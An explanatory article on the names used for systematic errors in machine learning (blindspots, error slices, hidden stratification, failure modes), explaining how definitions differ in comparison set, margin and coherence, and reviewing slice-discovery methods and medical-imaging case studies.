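# Hidden stratification, failure modes, blindspots and error slices: the names for systematic errors in machine learning and how they relate

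## Errors that cluster, and why they have so many names

A machine learning model makes a systematic error when it performs markedly worse on one recognisable kind of input than on the rest. An object recogniser may work well by day and badly at night, or a model that reads X-rays may miss a disease mostly in patients of one build. Such inputs often make up a small part of the data, so the model's average score can stay high. Researchers in several fields have studied the problem under different names, including blindspot, error slice, hidden stratification, failure mode and unknown unknown, and many papers treat two or more of these as equivalent.

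Most of this work concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "bicycle" or "no bicycle" for a photograph. The correct category for an input is its label, which usually comes from a person or from existing records. Developers fit the classifier to one collection of labelled examples and then measure it on a separate collection, the test set. Accuracy is the share of the test set on which the output matches the label. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of the inputs in a category that the classifier assigns to that category, such as the share of photographs containing a bicycle that it marks "bicycle". A photograph with a bicycle that it marks "no bicycle" is a false negative, and a photograph without one that it marks "bicycle" is a false positive.

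### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose the test set has 1,000 photographs, 800 taken in the daytime and 200 at night, and the classifier is right on 95% of the daytime photographs and 60% of the night ones. It then classifies 760 daytime and 120 night photographs correctly, for an overall accuracy of 88%. You can't tell from the overall accuracy that the errors are concentrated in the night photographs, which make up a fifth of the data but account for 80 of the 120 errors.

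Overall accuracy is an average of each group's accuracy, weighted by its share of the test set (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%), so the rarer the failing group, the less its errors lower the total. With only 50 night photographs among the 1,000, the same classifier would score just over 93%. Very different classifiers can also have the same overall accuracy. One that is right on 88% of both groups would score 88%, the same as the original. If retraining changed the original's accuracy to 96% by day and 56% at night, its overall accuracy would still be 88%, even though it failed more often at night.

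In real test sets too, a model's average error can hide a higher error on a small group. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model is measured by log loss, which rises as predictions get worse and is 0.69 for pure guessing. Its loss over all of the roughly 30,000 people is 0.35, which might seem acceptable. For people with a doctorate it is 0.56, closer to guessing than to the average, but there are only about 400 of them, too few to raise the average much.

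In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. It was 87% accurate on 22,281 test images. When they split the images by recorded attributes such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%, with a difference of one percentage point between men and women. When they used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups by similarity, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the classifier labelled almost every image "enlarged heart", including 98% of those without the condition.

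One group, largely men with a high body-mass index, had an accuracy of 89%, slightly above the average, but a recall of 10% (a rough estimate based on few cases, with an interval from about zero to 20%). Few people in the group had an enlarged heart, so a classifier that nearly always answered "no" scored well on accuracy while missing about nine in ten of those who did. Splitting the test set into groups therefore doesn't help much if the measure used within each group depends mostly on the more common answer.

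### Random errors and systematic ones

Many classifier errors form no pattern. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026), which covers systems that extract facts from medical records, distinguishes systematic errors, which share a common cause, from random errors, which differ from one another and have no single root cause. For example, a system makes a systematic error when it always misses a term because its dictionary lacks it, or always misreads a particular sentence structure. Random errors might come from a new misspelling in one record and a highly ambiguous phrase in the next.

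Systematic and random errors need different repairs. One new dictionary entry fixes every failure caused by the missing term. Each random error would need its own special rule, and Patterson and colleagues warn that enough special rules make the system worse elsewhere. They therefore regard random errors as the practical limit of a system, and say developers should document these errors and then decide whether to accept them. They put hallucinations in a separate category, because a language model can produce a mention that has no basis in the source text even when no rule is missing and the input is not unusual. Yet they advise developers to test whether error patterns correlate with prompt wording, input length or type of concept, so some hallucinations may turn out to be systematic.

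Patterson and colleagues define a systematic error by its cause. Researchers who work on images mostly require instead that the failing inputs share a property a person could put into words, whatever the cause. Errors that meet one definition usually meet the other. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) searched for regions of high error in a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and found a cluster of Spanish reviews that the model consistently classified as negative. These reviews share a language, and the likely cause of the errors is that the model had learned only from English sentences.

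Almost all of the individual reviews with the highest error had a wrong label, such as a complaint about a waste of money filed under four or five stars. These errors share a cause, but the cause is incorrect star ratings rather than a kind of review that the model handles badly. One could call them systematic under Patterson and colleagues' definition, but they are noise under the descriptive one. The descriptive definition is more common in the literature on blindspots and slices, and "systematic error" has that meaning from here on.

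### Why a describable group is worth finding

A developer who looks for patterns by hand may have to go through thousands of failures, many of them "random, one-off errors" (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021, *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*). The developer can test for a pattern and act on it only after someone has worked out what the failures have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car's vision system that misses stop signs in snow. With that description, the company can collect new photographs of snowy stop signs and check whether the system does worse on them. If it does, the company can gather more such footage for training, or hold back the release in places where it snows.

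Some evidence suggests that repairing a model group by group works. Cabrera and colleagues had practitioners look for patterns in written reports about an eyeglass detector that was over 99% accurate, and found that extra data from the groups the practitioners identified improved the model. Bissoto and colleagues used the groups they discovered to reduce the gaps between them, though only as a proof of concept. In the best-known case, from fairness research, Buolamwini and Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems were significantly less accurate for women with darker skin. Johnson and colleagues connect that finding with later changes in how people assemble face datasets and with public debate over how to govern the technology.

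A wrong description causes problems too. If the car's vision system does just as well in snow, the money for the snowy footage would have been better spent elsewhere, and the retraining may harm performance on other groups. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, 15 participants described groups of failures that algorithms had put together, and they often described the same group differently from one another.

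Chance can also produce what looks like a pattern. If a classifier makes purely random errors at a rate of 12%, about one in nine groups of ten photographs will contain three or more errors, for an accuracy of 70% or worse. In a group of 200, the same classifier would make about 24 errors, give or take five or so, and 80 errors would be virtually impossible. Searching many groups makes the problem worse. Chung and colleagues point out that if each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, eight tests have a 34% risk of at least one, and an automatic search may run through hundreds or thousands of candidates.

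The opposite mistake is to dismiss errors as random when they follow a pattern that nobody has named yet. Bissoto and colleagues found two groups of X-rays with much the same recorded attributes (both featured support devices such as tubes and lines), but recall was 39% in one group and 15% in the other. None of the more than 80 attributes annotated for that dataset explained the difference. Calling errors random is therefore often provisional, because it depends on which properties people have recorded.

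### Who uses which name

In medical imaging the established name is hidden stratification, from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), where it refers to subtypes of a disease that the labels leave out. Computer vision researchers mostly write about systematic errors and error slices, a slice being a subset of the data whose members share an attribute. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses both terms. Computer vision researchers also use "blindspot", which *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) pairs with "systemic error". In data management, Chung and colleagues look for "problematic slices". In human-computer interaction, Cabrera and colleagues prefer "systematic failures", while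 *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that systematic errors are sometimes called blind spots or unknown unknowns. Safety engineers, who have to argue that a car or a train is fit for use, tend to speak of weaknesses and failure modes, as in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025). Fairness researchers talk about bias or disparities between subgroups, usually demographic ones.

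The names probably vary partly because each community worked with different data. A census table has columns for sex and education, so a group is a filter on those columns. An X-ray archive may have only one coarse label per disease, so the problem first appears as missing categories. Fairness audits start from groups of people who already have a claim to equal treatment. Researchers have also had little incentive to agree on terms. Plumb and colleagues observe that researchers have emphasised new methods for finding blindspots more than formalising the problem.

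The names also cross between research areas, and a single paper may use several. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, work on chest X-rays, but they define "systematic failures" in terms of error slices and use "failure modes" for three ways in which training data can produce them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) begins with systematic errors on population groups, calls the groups error slices, and within a page also refers to failure modes and biases, with poor performance on darker skin as an example. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses both "failure modes" and "systematic errors" for what the same family of clustering methods finds. The search itself also has several names. According to *Divisi* (2025), subgroup analysis is sometimes called slice discovery, cluster analysis or rule mining.

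Some researchers say they treat the terms as equivalent. Cabrera and colleagues write that the literature has "no standard term" for systematic failures, and that they will use blind spots and unknown unknowns interchangeably with it. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that slices, subgroups and subsets are also used interchangeably. Other usages suggest that the terms are not all synonyms. Gannamaneni and colleagues count hidden stratification as one example of a failure mode, so the two terms are not equivalent. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) uses hidden stratification to explain why imaging systems with good average performance fail on some subsets, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues apply the name to the underperforming subsets themselves.

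The context within a single paper generally makes clear what a term means, but comparing papers is harder. Suppose one team reports that its algorithm recovers most of a model's blindspots, and another reports a lower figure for unknown unknowns. The first algorithm may well be better if the two terms mean the same thing. But if an unknown unknown must also be an input on which the model was confident, the teams worked on different tasks, and the two figures cannot be used to rank the algorithms. To compare such results, a reader has to know which terms are synonyms, which add a condition, and how much the added conditions change what a reported number measures.

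## Systematic error, blindspot and error slice: a group and a performance gap

Formal definitions of a systematic error specify a group of inputs and a gap between the model's performance on that group and its performance on some other inputs. Eyuboglu and colleagues define a slice as a group of inputs that share an attribute. "Photographs taken at night" is therefore a slice whether or not the model has trouble with it, but it is an error slice only if the model does worse on those photographs. Plumb and colleagues write that a systemic error (most researchers say "systematic") occurs when a model performs significantly worse on a meaningful subset of the data, and they call that subset a blindspot. A blindspot is thus the same kind of thing as an error slice.

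To check whether a group qualifies, we need to know which inputs to compare it with, how large the performance gap must be, and what makes the group more than an arbitrary collection. The table shows what five research teams chose. Where a definition sets no minimum gap, the table includes any minimum the team used to select models for its experiments.

| Source and term | Group | Comparison set | Margin | Coherence |
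|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyuboglu and colleagues: underperforming slice | Inputs that share an attribute, which may include the correct label | All data outside the slice | Depends on the application; 10 points of accuracy in the experiments | A concept familiar to an expert in the domain |
| Plumb and colleagues: blindspot | A set of images in the dataset | All other images in the dataset | "Significantly worse"; 20 points of recall in the experiments on photographs | One concept that a person can understand |
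| Johnson and colleagues: group where the model underperforms | All images of one class that match a written description | All images of that class, including the group | Adjustable; 20 points of accuracy in the main results | One concept that a person can understand |
| Gannamaneni and colleagues: systematic weakness | Samples that satisfy a rule about attributes chosen in advance | The whole test set, including the slice | "Significantly worse", with no number | Follows from the choice of attributes |
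| Liu and colleagues: error slice with an error attribute | Images of one class that have the attribute | Images of the same class that lack it | "Significantly worse"; 10 points of accuracy in the experiments | An attribute that is visible or has a clear meaning |

The teams also differ in what they count as one sample. For most of them, it is an image. Gannamaneni and colleagues also study object detectors, which have to find every pedestrian in a street scene, and there they count each pedestrian separately. A photograph with six pedestrians contributes six samples, and a slice such as "heavily occluded pedestrians" may include only two of them.

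### Comparing with the rest or with the whole

The comparison set affects the size of the gap even when nothing about the model changes. Suppose a slice makes up a share p of the data. As a weighted average, overall accuracy is then:

overall = p × inside + (1 − p) × outside

Subtracting the accuracy inside the slice from both sides gives:

overall − inside = (1 − p) × (outside − inside)

The left side is the gap to the whole, which Gannamaneni and colleagues use, and the bracket on the right is the gap to the rest, which Eyuboglu and colleagues use. The gap to the whole is always smaller, because the whole includes the slice, whose errors lower the average.

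Suppose a model is 80% accurate on a slice containing 60% of the data and 92% accurate on the rest. The gap between the slice and the rest is 12 points. Overall accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 92% = 84.8%, so the gap between the slice and the whole is only 4.8 points, or 0.4 × 12. With a margin of 10 points, a researcher who compares the slice with the rest would report a systematic error, but one who compares it with the whole would not.

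The choice hardly matters for rare slices. If the slice held 2% of the data instead of 60%, a gap of 12 points to the rest would be a gap of 11.8 points to the whole. But comparing with the whole can rule out a common slice however badly the model does on it, because the gap to the whole can't exceed 100 × (1 − p) points. Johnson and colleagues require a gap of more than 20 points to the average of the class. A group that makes up half of its class then has to trail the other half by more than 40 points to qualify. A group that makes up 80% of its class can't qualify even if the model gets every member wrong and everything else right.

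The comparison set can also change which of two slices looks worse. In the census data of Chung and colleagues, the income model's log loss is 0.35 overall, 0.41 for the 20,000 men and 0.45 for the 4,000 people in professional occupations. Compared with the whole dataset, professionals are the worse slice, with an excess loss of 0.10 against 0.06 for men. But men are the worse slice when each group is compared with everyone outside it. The loss for women is 0.22, so men have an excess of 0.19. The loss for people outside the professional occupations works out at about 0.33, so professionals have an excess of about 0.12.

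Chung and colleagues compare each slice with its counterpart, the rest of the data. They take the result for professionals as a sign that the model does about as badly on other people, so if a developer finds that loss unacceptable, the model is probably poor in general.

The conversion holds only if both comparisons use the same data and the performance measure is an average over individual inputs, such as accuracy, error rate or log loss. It also works for recall if p is the slice's share of the positive cases (the inputs that really belong to the category), because recall ignores all the others. Readers cannot calculate the gap to the rest from the gap to the whole and the size of the slice if a paper reports only measures that depend on how inputs rank against one another, such as the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random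 negative one).

### Comparing inside one class

Liu and colleagues compare images that have an attribute with images that lack it, but only within one class, such as X-rays that show an enlarged heart. This can uncover a failure that is hidden when the classes are mixed. Suppose a test set has 800 frontal chest X-rays, half of them with an enlarged heart, and the classifier is right on 90% of each half. The set also has 200 X-rays taken from the side, of which only 20 show an enlarged heart. The classifier is right on 4 of those 20 and on 176 of the other 180, so its accuracy on side views is 90%, the same as on frontal images. Among X-rays that show an enlarged heart, however, its accuracy is 20% on side views and 90% on frontal images.

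When both classes are counted together, the side views show no gap. Among patients with an enlarged heart, accuracy is 90% for frontal images and 20% for side views, a gap of 70 points. For their experiments, Liu and colleagues trained one model on very few side views of enlarged hearts, and it had this type of weakness.

Eyuboglu and colleagues can describe the same failure, because they allow the correct label to help define a slice ("side views that show an enlarged heart"). But they still compare the slice with all other data, including images of the opposite class, so when a whole class is hard, an ordinary group from that class can show a large gap. Suppose half the images in a dataset show an enlarged heart, and a classifier is right on 70% of those images and 98% of the others. If a group of enlarged hearts makes up 5% of the data and the classifier has its usual 70% accuracy on it,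 the accuracy on everything else is nearly 85%. The group therefore has a gap of almost 15 points and passes a 10-point margin. A comparison within the class would give a gap of zero, because the classifier is equally accurate on the other enlarged hearts.

In practice, the choice of performance measure may determine which images a group is compared with. Plumb and colleagues define a blindspot by comparison with all other images, but they give recall as an example of a measure, and recall counts only positive cases. In their experiments with artificial images, they also gave the discovery algorithms only positive cases. Their formal definition therefore resembles that of Eyuboglu and colleagues, but they measured something closer to the comparison that Liu and colleagues make.

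### How large the gap must be

"Significantly worse" can mean that the gap is too large to be a plausible result of chance (statistical significance) or that it is large enough to matter (practical significance). If a model is 89% accurate on 100,000 images inside a slice and 90% accurate on 100,000 outside it, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but few people would call a one-point gap a blindspot. In a slice of only 20 images, even a 12-point gap could easily be due to chance.

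Chung and colleagues use Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to check whether the loss is really higher inside the slice than outside. They then calculate an effect size, which is the difference between the two average losses divided by the typical spread of individual losses, so 1.0 means a difference of one standard deviation. By the rule of thumb they cite, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Their income model did worst on people with a doctorate, but the effect size for that group is only 0.33. The average losses clearly differ, but individual losses vary widely within each group.

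The margins of 10 and 20 points in the image studies mostly set how strong a failure had to be to serve as a test case. They are not estimates of how large a gap is harmful. Plumb and colleagues trained models on photographs with deliberately wrong labels for some groups, such as zebras, to create blindspots whose location they knew. This sometimes failed because a model could learn to recognise zebras anyway, so they kept a model only if its recall was at least 20 points lower inside each intended blindspot than outside. That left 65 of the first 90 set-ups. Eyuboglu and colleagues used their 10 points in the same way. Their formal definition leaves the margin to the application, which seems right, since a gap that is tolerable in a photo album might not be in a pedestrian detector.

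### Coherence

A large gap is easy to produce if any collection of inputs can count as a group. The model's accuracy on a group of all the images it misclassified is 0%, so no other group could have a higher error. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that this group would trivially satisfy a definition based on error alone. But the developer already knows which images the model got wrong, and grouping them together wouldn't help anyone predict the next failure. One image might show a bicycle behind a fence and another a bicycle on a poster.

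For this reason researchers also require a slice to be coherent, meaning that its members share one concept a person can understand. The model does far worse on the pile of mistakes than on "bicycles at night", but only the latter is coherent.

Coherence and high error together are still not enough, as an example from Plumb and colleagues shows. A model is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people, getting 180 of 200 right. A discovery algorithm looks for images with high error, so it may return only the 20 that the model gets wrong. They share an obvious description, and the model is 0% accurate on them. A developer who looks at them would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people, when it usually succeeds.

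Taken literally, the definition by Plumb and colleagues would count the 20 photographs as a blindspot, because they are a set of images in the dataset, one concept unites them, and the model does much worse on them than on the others. The definition lacks a requirement that the group include everything that fits its description. Johnson and colleagues include this requirement by defining the group as all images of the class that match the written description. They measure the gap on that group, estimating it from a sample because nobody has labelled every image for every possible description. The rules that Gannamaneni and colleagues use have the same effect, because every sample that satisfies the rule belongs to the slice. In the formal account by Eyuboglu and colleagues, every possible input either has the attribute or lacks it, so a new photograph of a zebra with people also belongs to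 the slice.

Plumb and colleagues use the zebra example to object to judging algorithms by the error rate of the images they return. A coherent set of returned images is evidence that a group exists, but it may be poor evidence that the model fails on that group. A later user study by Johnson and colleagues supports this caution.

A description may also be narrower than the real problem. Plumb and colleagues take an example from the paper on Domino, the discovery algorithm of Eyuboglu and colleagues. The true error slice was people wearing glasses, but the algorithm returned images of men wearing glasses. A developer could easily mistake this for a gender bias. Every returned image was in the true slice, and the images were coherent, so neither check would reveal the mistake. To find it, the developer would have to test the model on women wearing glasses.

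Researchers have not agreed on how complicated the uniting concept may be. With enough conditions, a description can fit almost any handful of inputs, down to a single person in a census table. Chung and colleagues therefore treat a slice as easier to interpret the fewer conditions it has. They would prefer "people in Germany", for example, to "people in Germany aged 20 to 40 in one particular postcode". Plumb and colleagues are more permissive in their tests with artificial images of simple shapes, where each blindspot has between five and seven defining features. One blindspot consists of images with a speckled background, a striped square of a certain colour and orange text. A person can understand that description but might hesitate to call it one concept, so two teams that agree on the wording of the coherence requirement could still disagree about whether this group meets it.

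### Groups from rules and groups from clusters

Coherence is easiest to guarantee when the data come with recorded attributes. Slice Finder, built by Chung and colleagues, searches for slices in tables such as the census data. A slice is a combination of conditions on the columns, such as "country is Germany and sex is male". The system first divides numerical columns into ranges, such as ages 20 to 30, because slices for exact values would be tiny. Its main search starts with single conditions and then adds more. It keeps a slice if the loss there is significantly higher than in the rest of the data and the effect size reaches a threshold that the user sets. It sorts the results by fewest conditions, then by largest size, then by largest effect.

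Slice Finder also leaves out a slice if a simpler version of it already qualifies. If "night" passes both tests, the user will not see "night and rain", even if the model is much worse in the rain. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this may hide the most interesting slices. Their own system, also called SliceLine, uses the same kind of rule but gives each slice a score:

score = α × (slice error ÷ overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of examples ÷ slice size − 1)

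The first part rewards a high error compared with the whole dataset, and the second penalizes small slices. The user chooses α, a weight between 0 and 1. By default, a slice must contain at least 1% of the data and at least 32 examples.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs and an overall error of 12%. The 200 night photographs have an error of 40%, and the 40 taken on rainy nights have an error of 70%. With α at 0.95, night scores about 2.0 and rainy nights about 3.4, so the narrower slice ranks first. The result depends heavily on the weight α. At α = 0.5, no slice could score above zero, because the reward would exceed the penalty only if the slice contained more errors than the whole dataset.

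The two systems search differently and also use different comparison sets: Slice Finder compares a slice with the rest of the data, and SliceLine compares it with the whole dataset. Sagadeeva and Boehm first describe Slice Finder as looking for slices where a model does worse than on the entire dataset, and mention the comparison with the rest only later. Even people who work on the problem can easily overlook this difference, but it can change which slice looks worst, as it does with men and professionals in the census data.

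Photographs rarely come with a table of attributes, so most methods for images start from a representation, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a neural network computes for each image. Images that the network treats as similar tend to have similar numbers, so they can be pictured as points close together. The Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, uses the representation in the last layer of the model under test. It searches for the centre and radius that give the points inside the highest average loss, counting images fully near the centre and less further out. Without a lower limit on size, the search could settle on a few extreme mistakes, so d'Eon and colleagues set a minimum, usually 2% of the dataset for images. Groups of about 0.1% were hard to describe, and groups of about 10% included too many images that the model handled well.

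The Spotlight has no comparison set. d'Eon and colleagues maximise the loss inside a region and ignore the loss everywhere else, so the region might have high loss simply because the model is bad in general. They also don't require the region to be coherent. They expect images with similar representations to have something in common that a person can see, then check by looking. Domino also groups images by their representations, but takes them from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It also uses the correct labels and the model's predictions, and a setting controls how much weight the errors have relative to the similarity of the images.

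Clustering can find groups that nobody has recorded. d'Eon and colleagues tested a classifier of perceived gender on FairFace, a collection of faces labeled for perceived age, race and gender. One region their method found consisted of faces in profile, and another contained many faces in shadow or partly covered. A search through rules could not have found either, because the dataset has no column for head angle or lighting. Plumb and colleagues note that recorded attributes are much less common in applied work than in research benchmarks, and that developers can only record the attributes they think of in advance.

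The weakness of clustering is that somebody has to work out what each cluster represents. Chung and colleagues considered clustering as a simple alternative to their rules but found it harder to interpret, because the members of a cluster can still differ widely in most of their attributes. A coherent concept may also be scattered across the representation. In a model that recognises neckties, Plumb and colleagues found a blindspot for ties without people. Photographs of cats wearing ties belonged to this blindspot but lay apart from the others in the representation, so an algorithm would probably return them as a separate group, and someone would have to notice that the groups belong together.

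Gannamaneni and colleagues combine the two approaches. They choose the attributes beforehand, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and degree of occlusion, have CLIP assign them to each pedestrian, and run a modified SliceLine on the resulting table. Every slice then has a description that a safety engineer can use. But CLIP makes mistakes, which put some pedestrians in the wrong slice. Suppose a detector misses 40% of heavily occluded pedestrians and 10% of the others, and only 70% of the pedestrians that CLIP marks as heavily occluded really are. The error rate in the marked group would be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%, which understates the true rate of 40%.

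They derive a correction for this, but its simple version assumes that the detector's errors do not depend on CLIP's. Their experiments indicate that this is not always true. A pedestrian who is hard for CLIP to recognise, for example, may also be hard for the detector.

### One idea under several names

Despite the differences in the table, "slice discovery" and "blindspot discovery" name the same research problem. The clearest evidence is that both terms are used for the same methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite the Spotlight and three other methods, by Kim and colleagues, Sohoni and colleagues, and Singla and colleagues, as earlier work on slice discovery for images and similar data. Plumb and colleagues list the same four as blindspot discovery methods, along with Eyuboglu and colleagues' Domino and their own algorithm, PlaneSpot.

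Plumb, Johnson, Cabrera and Talwalkar wrote both that paper and the later user study, where they switched terms and called both Domino and PlaneSpot "slice discovery algorithms". They write that they follow the earlier definition, but they also changed the comparison set. A blindspot had been a group on which the model does worse than on the remaining images, while an underperforming slice is one on which it does worse than on all images, including the group. Nothing suggests that they meant the new term to mark this change. The names are synonyms, and a reader can't tell from either one how the gap was measured.

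"Slice" has two meanings, an ambiguity that "blindspot" mostly avoids. In the user study, a slice is the set of images an algorithm returns, and a person looks at it and describes a "group" on which the model may or may not underperform. For Eyuboglu and colleagues, a slice can also be the real group the algorithm is supposed to find. Plumb and colleagues call the real group a "true" blindspot and the returned set a "hypothesized" one. In the zebra example, the 20 photographs would be a hypothesized blindspot, and there would be no true one.

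Some less formal names refer to the same thing. Gannamaneni and colleagues use "systematic weakness" for a coherent slice with above-average error, alongside "systematic error". d'Eon and colleagues use "systematic error", "failure mode" and "area of weakness" interchangeably. "Bug" comes from software engineering, and SliceLine describes its task as "model debugging". The word suggests a defect to repair but doesn't define a group or a gap. Some researchers look for bugs in image models by generating new pictures that cause mistakes instead of searching a fixed test set, so there may be no dataset in which to measure the group's share.

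"Subgroup", a common synonym for "slice", is the most neutral of these words because it does not imply a performance gap. Women are a subgroup in the census data even though the income model does better on them than on men.

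## Hidden stratification: subclasses that the labels omit

A group can be an error slice or a blindspot whether or not anyone has labelled it. Hidden stratification refers only to groups that the labels omit. In statistics, a stratum (literally a layer) is a subgroup of a population. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues introduced the term "hidden stratification" in a 2019 preprint and published a longer version of the study in 2020.

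Their example is the label "lung cancer", which covers both solid and subsolid tumours, whether near the centre of the lung or its edge. These look different on a scan and can mean different things for the patient, but the training data give them all the same label. "Lung cancer" is the superclass, and each kind of tumour is a subclass. The test set usually has the same coarse labels, so the developer can't filter the results by kind of tumour and can't easily see whether the model misses one kind.

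Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the list of possible labels the schema. Medical schemas are often short because only experts can add to them and experts are expensive. Short schemas are especially worrying in medicine because serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so a model's failure on the subclass doctors most need to catch may barely affect its average performance.

### Three ways to look for missing subclasses

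Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to measure hidden stratification, all of which need extra work only on the test set. In schema completion, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses before testing and labels the test images with them. A professional body could agree on such a list so that every developer reports results for the same subclasses. But the list contains only the subclasses that whoever wrote it thought of. Labelling every combination of disease type, patient group and image property is practically impossible, and a new treatment that changes how images look can make the list out of date.

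In error auditing, an auditor looks through the model's correct and incorrect answers for a recognisable kind of case that is more common among the mistakes. The auditor doesn't need a list of subclasses in advance and labels only those that look worrying. However, the method can miss subclasses that the auditor doesn't notice. If a dangerous subclass has five images in the test set, the model can get all five wrong without anyone seeing a pattern.

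In algorithmic measurement, a program searches for the subclasses, usually by clustering. If the model does worse on one cluster than on the superclass as a whole, the cluster may correspond to a missing subclass. This is also called slice discovery. With clustering, someone has to interpret each cluster, and a subclass may not form one.

### Experiments with known subclasses

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether missing subclasses matter in a controlled experiment on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs. It has 20 superclasses, such as marine mammals, each with five equally common subclasses, such as dolphins. They trained a model on only the superclass labels and measured its accuracy on each subclass. In the worst cases, accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower on a subclass than on its superclass.

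Any division into small groups produces some variation by chance, so they also shuffled the subclass labels within each superclass and repeated the calculation. The variance between the groups fell by 66% on average, so most of the original variation came from real differences between the subclasses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected four things to make a model fail on a subclass: few examples, inaccurate labels, features that are hard to see, and a spurious correlation that helps the model on the other subclasses. They used CIFAR-100 to test the first two directly. When they removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they instead gave a quarter of the dolphins a wrong superclass label, accuracy on dolphins fell to 73%. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71% when they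 removed the same share of examples, and to 73% when they mislabeled a quarter of them.

Only one factor changed at a time, so these results are better evidence about causes than the medical ones, where several of the factors usually occur together.

### How to read an AUC

Several of the medical results are AUCs. A classifier usually gives each image a score, and a threshold turns the score into an answer, such as "fracture" for anything above 0.5. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but tends to lower specificity, the share of disease-free images that the model marks as healthy. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

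Suppose the images of two patients with a fracture score 0.9 and 0.4, and the images of three patients without one score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has a fracture with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The image with the fracture scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

### Hips, bones and collapsed lungs

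Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a hip fracture model that two of them had trained with other colleagues in an earlier study, using X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its AUC was 0.994. A radiologist on the team used schema completion, labelling the fractures by location and visibility. The model missed about 2% of all fractures (sensitivity 0.981), but about 9% of cervical fractures, which are through the neck of the thighbone (0.911), and 10% of subtle ones (0.900).

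Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and cervical fractures 13%. Rarity is unlikely to fully explain the lower sensitivity for these two groups, since the rarest location, with 5% of the fractures, had a sensitivity of 0.957, not significantly below the overall figure.

The published version has the same medical figures as the preprint but adds that, for the hips, the subclass AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUC. Only the sensitivities differed significantly, at the threshold chosen for the model. An AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, while a hospital uses one, so a developer who compared only AUCs could have concluded that the model had no problem with the subclasses.

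The next dataset, MURA, consists of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". "Abnormal" includes fractures, metal implants and degenerative joint disease. A model trained on 13,942 cases and tested on 714 had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

Degenerative disease was the most common of the three subclasses, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the model's failure on it. But the original labels were poor, marking only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which makes labels from routine practice worse for those findings. Label quality can't explain everything either, because implants were rarer than fractures and had less accurate labels, yet the model found the metal, which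 is very bright on an X-ray, more easily. The team also thinks the failure on degenerative disease matters little to patients, because the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected.

The failure on collapsed lungs is more serious. A lung collapses when air gets between it and the chest wall, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The team examined a model for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that collapsed lungs without a drain were especially common among those the model missed. The team then labelled the test images for drains. The AUC was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

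About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall result mostly described treated patients, even though an untreated collapse can kill. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if the image showed a drain and 60% of the time if it did not. This is probably because the model had partly learned to recognise the drain, although small untreated collapses are also hard to see, even for radiologists.

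A subclass AUC depends on which negative cases the positives are compared with. If both subclasses were compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two subclass AUCs, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The reported overall AUC is 0.87, so the three figures probably do not rest on the same negatives and the same 80% share. The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 is too large for this discrepancy to change the conclusion.

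Finally, the team checked whether a simple clustering algorithm, k-means, could have found these subclasses without a radiologist. They grouped the test images of each superclass into two to five clusters by the model's internal representation, then compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster. It also partly separated some CIFAR-100 subclasses. For example, bears made up 36% of one carnivore cluster and 6% of the other.

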